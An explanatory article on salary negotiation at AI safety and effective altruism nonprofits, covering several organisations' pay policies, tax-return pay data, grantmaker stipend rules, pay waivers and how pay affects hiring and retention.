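# Whether and how to negotiate salary at AI safety and effective altruism nonprofits

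## How do these nonprofits and their funders decide what to pay?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It funds much of the work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many people who do this work are employed by nonprofits that rely on donations and grants, so people with job offers from these nonprofits often wonder whether asking for more money would take away from the work. The answer depends partly on how the employer decided what to offer, and employers in this field do that in very different ways.

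Suppose an engineer has an offer of $150,000 from an AI safety nonprofit and another of $220,000 from a software company. The company's offer is her outside option, the best job or grant she could take instead. Her reservation pay is the lowest figure at which she would still accept the nonprofit's job. Because she cares about the work, it may be well below $220,000, say $135,000. The nonprofit probably has a pay band, a range it set for the role or level before it met her. If the band runs from $140,000 to $170,000, both sides would accept any figure in it, and a negotiation only decides which one. The conversation is awkward because neither side knows the other's limit.

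The level an employer assigns a candidate can affect pay more than the candidate's position within a salary band. In 2024, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how dangerous the most advanced AI models are, advertised a single job with two bands. Its *Head of People* advert offered $275,000 to $315,000, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior hire with a narrower remit. The top of the lower band was about $35,000 below the bottom of the higher one.

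### Five pay policies

METR tries to pay close to what AI companies pay. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", and it matches pension contributions up to 8% of salary. In its job listings, METR (2026) offered members of technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 and was open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. A later advert, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, gave a range of $328,000 to $579,000.

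The word "base" matters here because companies often add shares to the salary, and a nonprofit has none to give. In an older listing, METR described its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". Candidates can still negotiate their level and their place in the salary range, whose top is about 1.8 times its bottom, and a few can negotiate a figure above the range. Since METR compares its pay with what the companies offer, an offer from one of them is directly relevant evidence.

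Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, applies an industry discount, deliberately paying people a set percentage less than they could earn at a company. In 2021 it announced salaries at industry rates minus 30%. Some readers defended the discount as fair for work the employee also cares about. Lightcone expected pay to start at $150,000 plus healthcare and was willing to go to $315,000 for someone who would make $450,000 elsewhere. In a hiring announcement from late 2025 or early 2026, it said its general policy was still 70% of industry pay, but with a cap somewhere around $300,000 to $400,000 because it could not match 70% of the $5 million salaries then on offer in parts of the AI industry. It advertised $160,000 to $300,000 for a senior designer and $100,000 to $300,000 for a campus manager.

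The cap means that people with the highest industry salaries take a discount of more than 30%. Pay set at 70% of an industry salary reaches $300,000 when that salary is about $430,000, and $400,000 when it is about $570,000. With pay capped at those amounts, someone who could earn $1 million would take a cut of 60% to 70%. Lightcone also set a minimum for an earlier job running the campus. It offered the higher of $120,000 or 30% below industry pay, so the full discount applied only to people who could earn more than about $171,000.

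Under such a policy, the percentage is hard to negotiate, so a candidate can gain more by negotiating the estimate of industry pay. Every $10,000 added to the estimate adds $7,000 to the salary. Lightcone has based its estimates on what people earned before, concrete offers from other employers, and estimates by independent evaluators with industry experience. It has also described its benchmark as a *conservative* industry salary in a similar kind of job, and a candidate could disagree with Lightcone about which job is similar.

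FAR.AI, another AI safety research nonprofit with an office in Berkeley, publishes a salary range. It has advertised $150,000 to $250,000 a year for a senior research engineer, depending on experience and location, with the possibility of more for exceptional candidates. This is the most conventional of the five arrangements, and candidates negotiate in the usual way, over how much of their experience counts, how their location should affect the figure, and occasionally whether they count as exceptional.

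AIM (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship), which trains people to found charities and helps them start, uses needs-based pay. It sets salaries by what each person needs for a modest life, regardless of seniority, performance or market rates. It had wanted to do this for years, but in practice it paid nearly everyone about the same, roughly £42,000 to £55,000. In 2026, after a staff survey revealed problems with that, AIM widened its full-time London range to between £40,000 and £90,000 before tax. Elsewhere, it adjusts the range by half the difference in living costs, so in a city 40% cheaper than London, the range would fall by 20%, to £32,000–£72,000.

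Each employee fills in a budget template that AIM never sees, then proposes a single salary figure and names the main circumstances behind it, such as dependants, health or debt. AIM does not haggle over the figure or judge lifestyle choices. It accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can responsibly afford, and it reviews salaries every April and whenever someone's circumstances change significantly.

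In the first round, AIM's average salary rose by about £10,000 and requests came in well below the ceiling, although outsiders had predicted that everyone would take the maximum. This is decent evidence about people who had already accepted AIM's old pay. AIM acknowledges that it is weaker evidence about future hires, since people with higher needs were less likely to have joined or stayed. The usual negotiating tools, such as a rival offer, are useless to a candidate here because they have no bearing on need. The candidate can still choose the first figure, and someone who names too low a figure out of modesty may be stuck with that salary until the next review.

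Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a significant part of their income to effective charities, publishes its principles along with the arithmetic. In Giving What We Can's *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* (2023), the organisation starts from the view that staff should earn enough to give away 10% of their income comfortably if they choose to. Its calculator then works as follows:

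- The base salary for the second band, which covers junior associates, equals the average income in Oxford.
- Each promotion, within a band or between bands, raises the base by 10%.
- The calculator adjusts half of the base for living costs where the employee lives.
- Experience adds £500 for each relevant year before joining and £1,000 for each year at the organisation, up to £10,000 in total.
- A few roles that the market pays very highly, such as software engineering, carry an extra "competitive skills bonus".

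The offer letter shows how the salary was calculated, so the candidate can negotiate by discussing the assumptions before she agrees. Some corrections are worth more than others. If the employer counts only four of her eight earlier years as relevant, correcting that is worth £2,000. If the base is £40,000 and she belongs one level higher, moving her up is worth £4,000 a year. The organisation says its salaries tend to be higher than at most nonprofits and lower than for similar roles in companies.

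### What staff actually earn

Policies and adverts give pay ranges, but the best public source in the United States for what people actually received is Form 990, the tax return on which a nonprofit lists the pay of its officers and highest-paid staff. As part of a pay review at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Kidd (2025) shared figures from the 2019 to 2023 returns of many AI safety and EA organisations in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*. Kidd found that staff in the field were highly paid, and that pay for equivalent roles differed a good deal between organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI. Kidd guessed that funding explained most of these differences and that inconsistent policies might explain some of them.

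The most common level of pay in the 2023 data was about $178,000. Kidd described the data as roughly lognormal, with a long tail of high earners, so the median should be somewhat higher. The returns leave out many people who earn less than $100,000. Kidd thought this hardly affected the medians, but that is less certain for an organisation's whole staff than for its senior people. The eleven paid people listed on METR's 2024 return account for only about half of its salary spending, and the rest went to staff whose individual pay is not public. The $178,000 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to pay for a junior operations job.

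Newer tax returns have appeared since Kidd's collection. The table below uses ProPublica's pages for METR (*Model Evaluation And Threat Research*) and Redwood (*Redwood Research Group Inc*). The FAR.AI figures come from Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC* page for 2023 and from Siviq for a later year; both sites republish tax data. All figures exclude benefits.

| Organisation and year | Chief executive | Technical staff listed |
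|---|---|---|
| Redwood, 2023 | $272,175 | $171,449 to $314,931 |
| Redwood, 2024 | $272,164 | $141,452 and $314,922 |
| FAR.AI, 2023 | $143,628 | no comparable figure |
| FAR.AI, later year | $229,331 | $135,342 and $135,623 |
| METR, 2024 | $242,770 and $248,374 (two people held the title) | $144,693 to $268,462 |

Redwood's chief executive earned nearly twice as much as FAR.AI's in 2023. FAR.AI had closed much of that gap by the later tax return, but the research staff it listed still earned less than half of what Redwood's chief scientist earned in 2024.

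The returns can make annual pay look lower than it was. Four of the five technical staff on Redwood's 2023 return left during that year, so their figures cover only part of it. One of them is listed at $178,673 for the months to June 2023 and at $384,872 for the whole of 2022. Several METR staff also received between $52,000 and $94,000 from a related organisation. The table includes this money, but the first column of the return does not, so using that column alone would underestimate their pay by about 22% to 40%.

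The returns also go out of date quickly. The highest total in METR's 2024 list is $268,462, but by 2026 METR was advertising technical jobs that started at $285,548, so a candidate who relied on the tax return would have asked for too little. Some employers post their returns themselves. FAR.AI, for example, has its returns for 2022 to 2024 on its transparency page.

Current pay at AI companies is harder to establish. In February 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines sought a research engineer in San Francisco at $350,000 to $475,000, according to Jobera's *Research Engineer, Infrastructure, Numerics* (2026). That range is within METR's range for technical staff, which is consistent with METR's stated aim. A 30% discount would reduce it to $245,000 to $332,500. But one advert on a job board is weak evidence about the market, and shares can add a lot to a company salary, so a candidate's own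 offers are a better guide.

Pay is lower outside the Bay Area and outside technical research. In 2026, the Simon Institute, a think tank working on AI governance and international diplomacy, offered 100,000 to 140,000 Swiss francs for specialist jobs in Geneva or remote, according to Snow's round-up of vacancies.

### What funders will pay for

Some people in the field have no employer and negotiate with a grantmaker directly. The Long-Term Future Fund gives many of its grants to individuals who do AI safety research or train for it. In 2023 it described how its managers commonly decide on the size of a personal stipend, once they have decided that the applicant is worth funding:

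1. The manager estimates what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where she plans to do the project.
2. The manager compares the amount she requested with 70% of that estimate.
3. If the two are close, the fund grants what she asked for.
4. If they differ significantly, the manager considers moving the grant up or down, taking into account such things as her track record. Managers cut a high request more readily than they raise a low one.

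The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds, its parent organisation, then reviewed the amount. The fund used the 70% figure especially for new and unproven grantees. It said it wanted to let people move into the work without huge sacrifices, while saving money and discouraging "grifters".

An applicant who could earn $200,000 in industry has a benchmark of $140,000. If she asks for $100,000, the manager might raise the grant but quite possibly will not, so she may receive only what she asked for. If she asks for $180,000, the manager will probably look for a reason to bring the figure down, and she may end up near $140,000. The procedure is therefore more likely to correct a request that is $40,000 too high than one that is $40,000 too low.

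A high request can still hurt an application. One of the fund's managers described comparing an expensive grant with the larger number of barely worthwhile grants that the same money would fund. By that test, a project at $180,000 has to be 1.8 times as good as it would need to be at $100,000. The test is hardest to pass when money is short, as it was in mid-2023, when the fund had put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its own bar. Asking for the benchmark is therefore a small risk for a strong applicant, but a borderline applicant might lose the grant by doing so.

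The choice of comparison job affects pay more than any argument about the percentage. A reader asked the fund why it used industry salaries when most of its individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research. The fund replied that professors get part of their compensation as prestige and tenure, which it cannot provide. It added that many of its grantees could take jobs in big technology companies or finance, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. The 70% benchmark would be $280,000 for a comparison job at $400,000 and $105,000 for one at $150,000.

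In practice the fund rarely paid sums like $280,000 for a year of one person's time. Its year-long research stipends between September 2022 and April 2023 ranged from under $10,000 to $220,000, and several were between $80,000 and $120,000. Either the fund thought many of these people would earn modest pay in industry, or they asked for less than the benchmark and received it. A grant of $100,000 is worth less than a salary of $100,000 because the fund provides no health insurance, office or operations support, so applicants should include those costs in their requests.

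A grantmaker who uses the same 70% norm says the percentage varies with what the applicant could earn in industry. Someone who would earn $300,000 there would probably get less than 70% of it, while someone who would earn $50,000 might get all of it or more. The grantmaker also considers the applicant's needs and the quality of the research.

The procedure dates from 2023, and the chair who reviewed grants under it was about to step down, so an applicant should ask whether the fund still uses it. She also shouldn't assume that other funders follow it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported Lightcone, make their own decisions about budgets.

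Funders also affect the pay of salaried staff, but indirectly, through the budget the employer has raised. Giving What We Can lists "What would funders approve of?" among the questions behind its pay policy. The effect is clearest at the new charities AIM helps start. Their founders choose their own salaries, and AIM sets no ceiling, but their pay comes out of a seed grant. When AIM announced its new salary range, one reader pointed out that many of those grants were too small to pay two founders £90,000 each.

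## Does asking for more money conflict with the mission?

Suppose the engineer with the $150,000 offer asks for $165,000 and gets it. The nonprofit now has $15,000 less for everything else. She would have accepted $135,000, so the nonprofit gains nothing from the extra pay unless it keeps her there longer or helps her work better. If it does neither, her request does cost the cause something. How much depends on what the nonprofit would have done with the $15,000 and on what she does with it.

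### The case against asking

*Consider Earning Less* (ElliotJDavies, 2023) suggested that people whose jobs depend on EA donors should volunteer to earn less if they could afford it. Pay in the movement had come under upward pressure in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new grantmaker, was encouraging ambition. By mid-2023, good projects could not find funding and organisations were likely to lay people off, yet salaries had not come down. ElliotJDavies planned to go down to "minimum wage" that October, and argued that employees who did not know which of them would lose their jobs would all prefer a pay cut to layoffs. The post made exceptions for people whom a cut would push into hardship or make less productive, and for unusually strong candidates who might turn down an important job over the money.

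The argument is strongest when the employer's budget is fixed and it has good people waiting to join. At a charity with ten staff on $150,000 each, a $15,000 rise for everyone costs as much as an eleventh job. But if a charity has money for three engineers and can find only one, paying her $15,000 more displaces nobody this year. The charity could otherwise have saved that money or asked its funder for less next year, so the loss is whatever the funder's next grant would have achieved. The post describes the shortage in 2023, so a candidate today needs to know whether her own employer is short of money or of good applicants.

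Even at a charity short of money, one person's pay cut can distort staffing decisions. A commenter compared it to a grant that the organisation can spend only on employing that person. In a layoff, managers may keep the person on half pay and dismiss a more productive colleague on full pay.

Employers can also push up pay by bidding for the same people. If two AI safety nonprofits compete for a researcher and raise her salary from $150,000 to $170,000, the field pays $20,000 more for the same researcher. Critics of EA pay also argue that even a market salary is too much, because these jobs already offer meaningful work, like-minded colleagues and status in the community. They worry that rich organisations outbid new ones, which are at the stage when a good hire would help most. Some want funders or employers to agree on a salary formula, but in the United States, competing employers who agree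 to fix pay can break antitrust law.

The bidding argument holds only if the pool of candidates is fixed. If higher pay brings someone in from a software company, the field gains a worker for the extra money. Defenders of current salaries point out that many candidates could work in software or consulting, and that EA employers generally pay more than other nonprofits but less than those industries. The objection therefore applies much more to a candidate who uses one EA nonprofit's offer to bargain with another than to one whose alternative is a job in industry.

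A third worry, based on the idea of a commitment filter, is that high pay lets in applicants who do not care about the mission, while low pay screens them out. Much of this worry dates from 2022, when EA had plenty of money. By far the most popular post on the EA Forum's *Remuneration & salaries* page is from April 2022 and is about whether free spending was damaging the movement's reputation and judgement.

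Defenders of the filter say that commitment matters in nearly every job at a small organisation. In their view, a researcher who cares less about impact may choose the most interesting question over the most useful one, and an operations manager who cares less may hire people with similar priorities until they are the majority. One defender worried that salaries above $150,000, or above 120% of the market rate, would become normal, but had no objection to $80,000.

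Schubert (2022) doubted that accepting low pay is a good signal of commitment to EA principles (*Remuneration in effective altruism*). Some very committed people won't accept low pay, while many people in the wider charity sector will, even though they have little interest in finding the most effective ways to help. A commenter added that low pay also screens out committed people with children, medical bills or student loans. Schubert thought employers should assess the traits they want directly. Defenders of using low pay as a filter reply that direct assessment gets harder as more applicants learn what to say in an interview.

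The argument that low pay filters applicants is about the advertised salary. An engineer with an offer has already applied at that salary and passed the employer's tests, so asking for $15,000 more cannot change who applied. It could change what the employer thinks of her. One charity head wrote that someone who demanded $150,000 and would otherwise walk away did not sound serious about helping others. But that was a reaction to an ultimatum, and the engineer can ask whether there is room in the salary band without threatening to leave.

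### The landscaper and the hedge

Some people think it is fair for staff to accept less pay because they want the result too. A commenter on the 2021 announcement of Lightcone Infrastructure's 30% discount gave the example of two neighbours who both want a hedge between their properties. One of them is a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour. If the other pays her full rate, he bears the whole cost of something they both wanted. The commenter thought the fair price was lower and depended on how much each of them valued the hedge, but did not calculate it.

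Suppose the job takes ten hours, so the landscaper gives up $1,000 of other work. The hedge is worth $900 to her neighbour and $600 to her. Together they get $1,500 of value for $1,000, a gain of $500. If he pays her $650, each comes out $250 ahead, and her rate is $65 an hour.

Another commenter replied that the answer changes when many more people benefit. If twenty households enjoy the hedge equally, each one's share of the cost is $50, so the other nineteen should pay the landscaper $950 in total. The commenter would have everyone who cares about the hedge put in money first and then hire someone at the market rate, who could choose to donate some of her fee.

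AI safety work is much more like the second hedge, since nearly everyone benefits if it succeeds. A defender of the discount could answer that most of those people will never contribute, so the cost falls on the donors and staff who care. But nothing in the example explains why the engineer should cover 30% of the cost of her own work, when a donor may be far richer than she is.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the reasoning in the example also gives candidates a bad incentive. If an employer pays people less the more they share its values, a candidate can earn more by hiding how much she cares. The landscaper has the same incentive, because if her neighbour believed the hedge was worth nothing to her, he would have to pay at least $1,000 to get it.

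### Waiving pay instead of donating it

Some people would give any extra salary to charity anyway. They can take the money and donate it, or they can ask to be paid less than the employer is willing to pay, which is called a pay waiver. *Passing Up Pay* (Kaufman, 2022) compares the two for Kaufman's own family. He had recently left a job he did to earn money to donate, and he and his wife Julia now both worked for organisations he thought worth funding. They were giving away half their income, and he assumed their employers would pay them a combined $300,000.

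| | Donate half | Take lower pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $300,000 | $130,000 |
| Donation | $150,000 | $0 |
| Taxes the couple pay | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Taxes their employers pay | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| What the couple keep | $99,000 | $99,000 |

The family is equally well off either way, but total tax is $33,000 lower with the waiver, and the employers get that saving. At full pay they spend $322,000 on the couple, including tax, or a net $172,000 if the couple donate the $150,000 back to them. At the lower pay they spend $139,000.

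The saving arises because donations reduce only federal income tax. Social Security tax (12.4%), Medicare tax (2.9%) and Massachusetts income tax (5%) all apply to pay before donations are deducted. A similar saving can arise outside the United States. A commenter in Germany cut his salary for the rest of 2023 and expected to contribute several thousand more than he could have by donating, because social security costs would be lower.

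The waiver leaves the couple's employers $183,000 better off, whereas donating gives a charity $150,000. Donating is therefore the better choice only if another charity would do at least 22% more good per dollar. Another commenter put the usual tax loss from donating in the United States at between 20% and 42%, depending on whether the donor can deduct the gift from federal income tax. At those rates, the other charity would have to do between 25% and 70% more good per dollar.

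People disagree about how often that happens. One reader of *Consider Earning Less* thought that most EA staff do not work for the organisation they consider the best place for an extra dollar, and that the dollar could easily do more than twice as much good there. Another replied that if the big funders do their job well, an extra dollar should achieve about the same everywhere they give. But Daniel Eth, commenting on Kaufman's post, preferred to take the salary and make small political donations, because campaign finance law stops large donors from filling gaps in political funding.

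Employees are also poor judges of whether their own employer is the best use of the money. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Should effective altruism have a norm against donating to employers?*, pointed out that believing in an employer makes it more pleasant to work there and easier to persuade others to give. He had donated to his own employer in the past, but by 2016 he thought doing so made sense mainly for very small or new organisations, which staff may understand much better than any outside donor.

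The employer must also have been willing to pay the higher salary. If it could have hired someone just as good for less, or would never have found the money, the employee has given up less than she thinks. Even a figure that was accurate at first can become inaccurate because nobody checks whether the organisation would still pay it, which matters more for larger waivers.

Even a real saving may not stay with the employer. If a large funder would otherwise have covered the cost, it can give the employer less and spend the difference on other grants. Kaufman did not mind, because he liked how those funders spent their money, and he noted that the same thing happens with donations. Peter Hartree, another commenter, stopped waiving pay at a well-funded EA organisation for this reason and began supporting individuals whom other funders might miss.

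Kaufman raised his own objections to salary waivers. It is easier to pressure people into accepting lower pay than into donating, and managers could end up doing so if funders started treating waivers as a sign of confidence in an organisation. Waivers also make later raises awkward. He imagined someone who takes $75,000 from an employer willing to pay $100,000. If her work becomes worth $120,000 and she would take $90,000, she has to ask for a raise, even though she could already get the same $15,000 by waiving less. Going back to full pay might look disloyal, and a mortgage lender will count only the pay she receives. He still thought waivers made sense for most people who would otherwise donate to their employer or to an organisation that competes with it for funds.

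Two years after leaving Google, Kaufman asked for a salary waiver of his own, worth $15,000 a year, or 10% of his pay. He was asking others to fund his work and liked the idea of contributing to it himself. He did not want waivers to become a norm, and worried particularly about junior staff and people with little savings. In August 2025 he raised the waiver to $135,000 a year because his salary had gone up and Julia's employer had stopped supporting voluntary pay reductions. A candidate who plans to waive pay should therefore check that the employer allows it.

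### The case for asking

An employee can share her employer's mission and still want money to go to other causes as well. An engineer at an AI safety nonprofit may also care about causes that neither her employer nor its donors will fund, such as global poverty or farm animal welfare. Some advocates of negotiating therefore treat it as a trade between parties with different values, in which the employee works on her employer's priorities in return for money she can spend on her own.

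Her own savings are among those priorities. The same advocates find it absurd that people who have worked in EA for years have to worry about paying their bills. Savings also make it easier to take risks, such as leaving a secure job to start a project. But the advocates admit that many people in the movement hardly seem to care about their salaries when they trust each other, and that such trust can be worth far more than an extra $10,000, so by their own reasoning, pressing hard for a small sum can be a bad trade.

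Whether the trade is good for the world depends on what she does with the money. If she donates it to a charity effective enough to make up for the money lost to tax, the mission gives her no reason not to ask. If she spends it, she gains at the cause's expense, and arguments about efficiency can't settle how much she owes. Taken to its conclusion, the case against asking would require her to give up every dollar above the lowest salary she would accept, and probably more. Few people who make this case go that far, and *Consider Earning Less* was explicitly for people already interested in earning less.

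People can also use pay to judge where their work is most valuable. Schubert thought EA funders should use higher pay to attract people to the jobs with the most impact. Suppose the engineer would do more good at one nonprofit, but a second offers her $20,000 more. If the first can afford to match the offer, asking it to may lead her to the job where she does more good, at a low cost compared with the value of her work.

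This works only if employers can pay roughly what the work is worth to them, and many cannot. The charity head who disliked ultimatums pointed out that a job might produce £1 million of impact a year, more than four times the charity's budget. A higher offer may show only that one employer has richer funders. It is better evidence of what the work is worth when the same funders support both employers and could move money between them.

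Schubert argued for substantial pay partly because EA's funding had improved. A year later, *Consider Earning Less* argued for lower pay because funding had worsened. Both arguments depended on a judgment about whether money or people were scarcer at the time, and Schubert acknowledged having no hard data on how pay affects impact.

### Asking a company for money to donate

The conflict does not arise for someone who works at an ordinary company in order to donate. If she negotiates another $10,000 from a software firm and gives it away, the money comes from shareholders, and the charity gains whatever is left after tax. Evidence Action's *Five completely unselfish reasons to ask for more money at work* repeats this argument from a *Forbes* article and suggests donating the money to Evidence Action's own programmes.

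One EA Forum member proposed free salary negotiation coaching for people who pledged to donate part of their raise. The proposal assumed an average raise of $5,000, half of it donated, and coaching at about $130 an hour. If one hour is enough, charities receive roughly $19 for every dollar spent on coaching. These figures are guesses, but the scheme would still cover its costs if the coaching were much less effective.

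The same coaching does much less good if the $5,000 comes from an AI safety nonprofit. One charity then loses $5,000 and another gains $2,500 before tax, so the second would have to do at least twice as much good per dollar to make up the loss. Advice to negotiate hard and donate the money is therefore poorly suited to nonprofit jobs.

### Should a low salary count as a donation?

The engineer gives up salary even if she negotiates well. At $150,000 she earns $70,000 (32%) less than the software company would pay her, and at $165,000 she earns $55,000 (25%) less. Some people in the movement argue that charities and donors should count this salary sacrifice as a donation.

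Giving What We Can applies a narrower rule to its members' giving pledges. It told Kaufman that waived pay counts towards the pledge if the waiver is voluntary and easy to reverse. The engineer's $70,000 gap would not count, because she cannot get that money from the nonprofit by changing her mind. If the nonprofit agrees to pay her $165,000 and she then waives $15,000 of it, that $15,000 can count.

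Taking less than market pay can also distort comparisons between charities. Suppose a small charity would cost $400,000 a year to run at market pay, but its two founders each take $50,000 less. Its costs fall to $300,000, so it appears to achieve a third more per dollar than an identical charity that pays its founders in full. The charity paying full salaries looks worse to donors for no good reason, and its founders may feel they have to cut their own pay to compete. The charity with underpaid founders also looks cheaper to expand than it is, since the next person it hires may want a full salary.

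Some staff at Giving What We Can waive pay, but it still budgets for their full salaries so that it can afford replacements if they leave. In its cost-effectiveness calculations, it would ideally record the full salaries as a cost and the waived part as income.

Not everyone wants the pay sacrifice to be so visible. One donor was more inclined to give to organisations whose staff accept low pay because they believe in the cause. Another commenter expected people to give up less pay if they were offered a market salary and had to choose to reduce it, much as fewer people become organ donors when they have to opt in. If that is right, charities save money partly because staff don't notice how much pay they are giving up.

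A low opening request hides the gift in the same way. If the engineer asks for only $140,000 out of generosity, the employer will probably budget $140,000 for the job, and she will have to negotiate to get any more. If she agrees to $165,000 and then waives $25,000, the employer still pays $140,000 but knows the job's full cost. She can also end the waiver if her circumstances change.

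## Does low pay drive people away, and does negotiation make pay less fair?

An extra $15,000 for the engineer is worth paying if the nonprofit would otherwise lose her. Employers in this field rarely publish figures on how often they lose people over pay, but AIM did in 2026. It was explaining why it had changed its pay policy, so it had a reason to emphasize the old policy's problems.

### Losing people over £5,000

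AIM reported that it had lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months because of a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. When it tried to headhunt promising people, salary was the most common reason they turned it down. In a staff survey that April, 35% said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within 12 months if their pay didn't change. 47% relied financially on a partner, family or friends, and 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted to.

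These percentages come from very few people. AIM has 20-odd staff, and all the percentages it published fit a survey with 17 respondents. If so, the 35% are six people, and two different answers would have reduced the figure to 24%. AIM ran the survey as the first step towards a new pay policy, which gave staff a reason to mention any dissatisfaction. It did not report how many people had left over pay. The lost candidates are better evidence because they made real decisions, although AIM did not say how much better they were than the people it hired instead.

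The median survey respondent somewhat disagreed that they felt comfortable asking for a salary that met their needs, and AIM's write-up described a subtle culture of shame about money. Managers could therefore receive few requests for raises and wrongly conclude that everyone was content.

Leaders of other charities have been less sure that pay matters. In December 2018 Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which assesses animal charities, surveyed 51 animal and EA organisations and received 20 replies, mostly from executive directors. Eleven thought that changing how they paid people would help them attract talent, and seven thought it would not. Seven thought it would help them keep existing staff, seven disagreed, and four were unsure. Three-quarters believed their staff were satisfied with their pay, yet 65% thought staff should get more, and all of those blamed a lack of funds. ACE influences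 donations to animal charities, so some respondents may have given answers they thought it wanted.

If an employer with nearly flat pay offers one candidate an extra £5,000, it may have to give everyone else the same increase. With 20 staff, that would cost £100,000 a year. Jayachandran describes two NGOs with this problem in *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*. Each wanted to hire someone who was keen on the job but earned considerably more at a funder. Matching that person's pay would have meant paying a new hire more than their supervisor, and then raising many other salaries. Neither NGO thought its first choice was enough better than the other candidates to justify the total cost.

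Whether a general raise is worthwhile depends on how many more good people it brings in. Suppose ten people each earn $100,000 and do work worth $1 million a year. If a 20% raise for everyone attracts an eleventh person, payroll rises by $320,000 and the new person adds $1 million. If it takes a 100% raise to attract that person, payroll rises by $1.2 million, which is more than the new person adds. The break-even raise is about 82%. People who hire for EA organisations disagree about which case is more realistic. One guessed in 2021 that doubling salaries would expand the talent pool by only about 10%, while others expected a better response and higher retention too, but none of them had data that could settle the question.

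### People who never apply

The best-known report that pay seldom matters comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. In 2016 its co-founder Benjamin Todd started an EA Forum discussion, *Is the community short of software engineers after all?*, because several EA organisations were struggling to hire engineers. Someone who hired for 80,000 Hours, almost certainly Todd, wrote that salary had not often been a deciding factor, though it seemed to matter more to engineers. He estimated that most of these organisations were offering between 25% and 75% of the market rate.

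Another commenter asked how he would know. Suppose 40 people would be good at a job, but 36 of them won't work for less than $60,000 and have heard that the organisation pays less. Only the other four apply. Salary may seem unimportant in every interview, even though it has already kept 90% of the good candidates from applying.

Todd replied that 80,000 Hours often advertised jobs without a salary and that people had different minimums, so he expected to see some trade-off between pay and quality among those who applied. Looking for that trade-off would detect a gradual effect, but it might miss a large group who had all ruled out the job. He also said that the candidates who cared most about salary were usually not the ones he was most excited to hire. Salary will rarely decide whether an employer who thinks that way gets the person it wants, because it has already marked down the people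 who would decide based on salary.

In the same discussion, a software engineer who lived on about $40,000 and donated about $50,000 listed five reasons for not applying to EA organisations. The fourth, after location, dull technical work and a lack of the right skills, was a fear that they would not pay the $40,000 or more he needed. Todd told him that all the jobs paid more than that, and several paid around $70,000. With three other reasons ahead of pay, correcting his mistake might not have been enough, but his case shows that an employer's reputation for low pay can deter people its actual salaries would satisfy. AIM worried about the same thing in 2026 and asked people who had ruled it out because of pay to look again.

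Low pay also changes who applies. AIM concluded that it selects for commitment, but also for people with modest needs, savings, family money or a higher-earning partner. Consistent with this, 47% of its staff relied on other people's support, though AIM had no comparison group of people who had stayed away.

Critics of low EA salaries have made the same argument. Some talented people care little whether they earn 60% or 90% of the market rate, but others can't take the job at 60%. An employer that pays 60% hires only from the first group, and may think it has lost nothing because the people it hires are capable and committed.

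The people it misses are likely to be older and more experienced. They can usually earn more elsewhere and are more likely to have children or a mortgage. EA organisations have often complained of a shortage of experienced managers and specialists while turning away many promising graduates, and low pay would help explain both. Low pay would be only part of the explanation, since the movement is young and has few experienced people to begin with.

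### When good pay keeps people too long

Jayachandran, an economist, raised the opposite worry. She had the impression that GiveWell, which researches and funds effective charities, paid many of its staff more than they could earn elsewhere. Those staff might stay even if they thought they could do more good at another charity, because moving would mean a large pay cut. Jayachandran called this "job lock". She thought higher pay across the sector would be good, but that high pay at a few organisations had drawbacks for the rest.

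A commenter who had been chief economist at one research nonprofit and sat on the board of another described a steady loss of talented people to funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. He argued that funders have looser budgets, while a charity must also worry about how donors will react to the top salaries on its Form 990. A GiveWell employee confirmed that its written pay policy did not account for the effect on other organisations.

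Coefficient Giving has tried to make leaving easier. Sam Anschell, a grantmaker there, wrote in a comment on *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* that it had begun offering modest severance to staff who left voluntarily. Over the following year, several colleagues moved to lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits, although Anschell didn't know whether more would have left if Coefficient Giving had paid less. Severance helps with the risk of moving and the first few months on a lower salary, but it can't close a lasting gap. If someone leaves a $170,000 job for one at $130,000, three months' severance at the old salary is $42,500, which covers the difference for about a year.

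As with bidding between nonprofits, the harm depends on whether well-paid staff would otherwise work in industry or at another charity. Jayachandran suggested that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish data on where their staff come from and go next, which would help answer this.

### Higher pay without negotiation

An employer can raise pay without negotiating, so evidence that low pay drives people away does not by itself justify negotiation, though it is often used that way. Suppose a nonprofit offers two engineers $150,000 for the same job. One asks for more and gets $165,000, and the other accepts the offer. The $15,000 gap has nothing to do with their work, and if both get 3% raises every year, it will grow to about $17,400 in five years. For the same total of $315,000, the nonprofit could have paid each of them $157,500.

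However, if the first engineer would refuse anything below $160,000, the nonprofit would lose her by splitting the money equally. To keep her and pay both engineers the same, it would have to spend $320,000. Negotiation lets it pay more to people who would otherwise leave without raising everyone's pay, but people who would have stayed also get more if they are better at asking.

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) decided that the unfairness was the bigger problem. Its executive director used to set wages by considering what similar organisations paid, what ACE could afford and what candidates negotiated. ACE replaced this with a formula because negotiating skill and charisma don't necessarily match a job's responsibilities. Under the formula, the level of the role determined 90% to 100% of a person's wage, and a flat annual raise for time at ACE made up the rest.

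The formula left out everything else a candidate might argue about. ACE excluded earlier experience partly because judging its relevance was subjective and would reward good negotiators. Its executive director, for example, thought that years in childcare and orchestral performance had been useful preparation for the job, though ACE might not normally have counted them. ACE excluded job performance because it expected good work from everyone and doubted that pay had much effect on mission-driven staff once they could cover their basic expenses.

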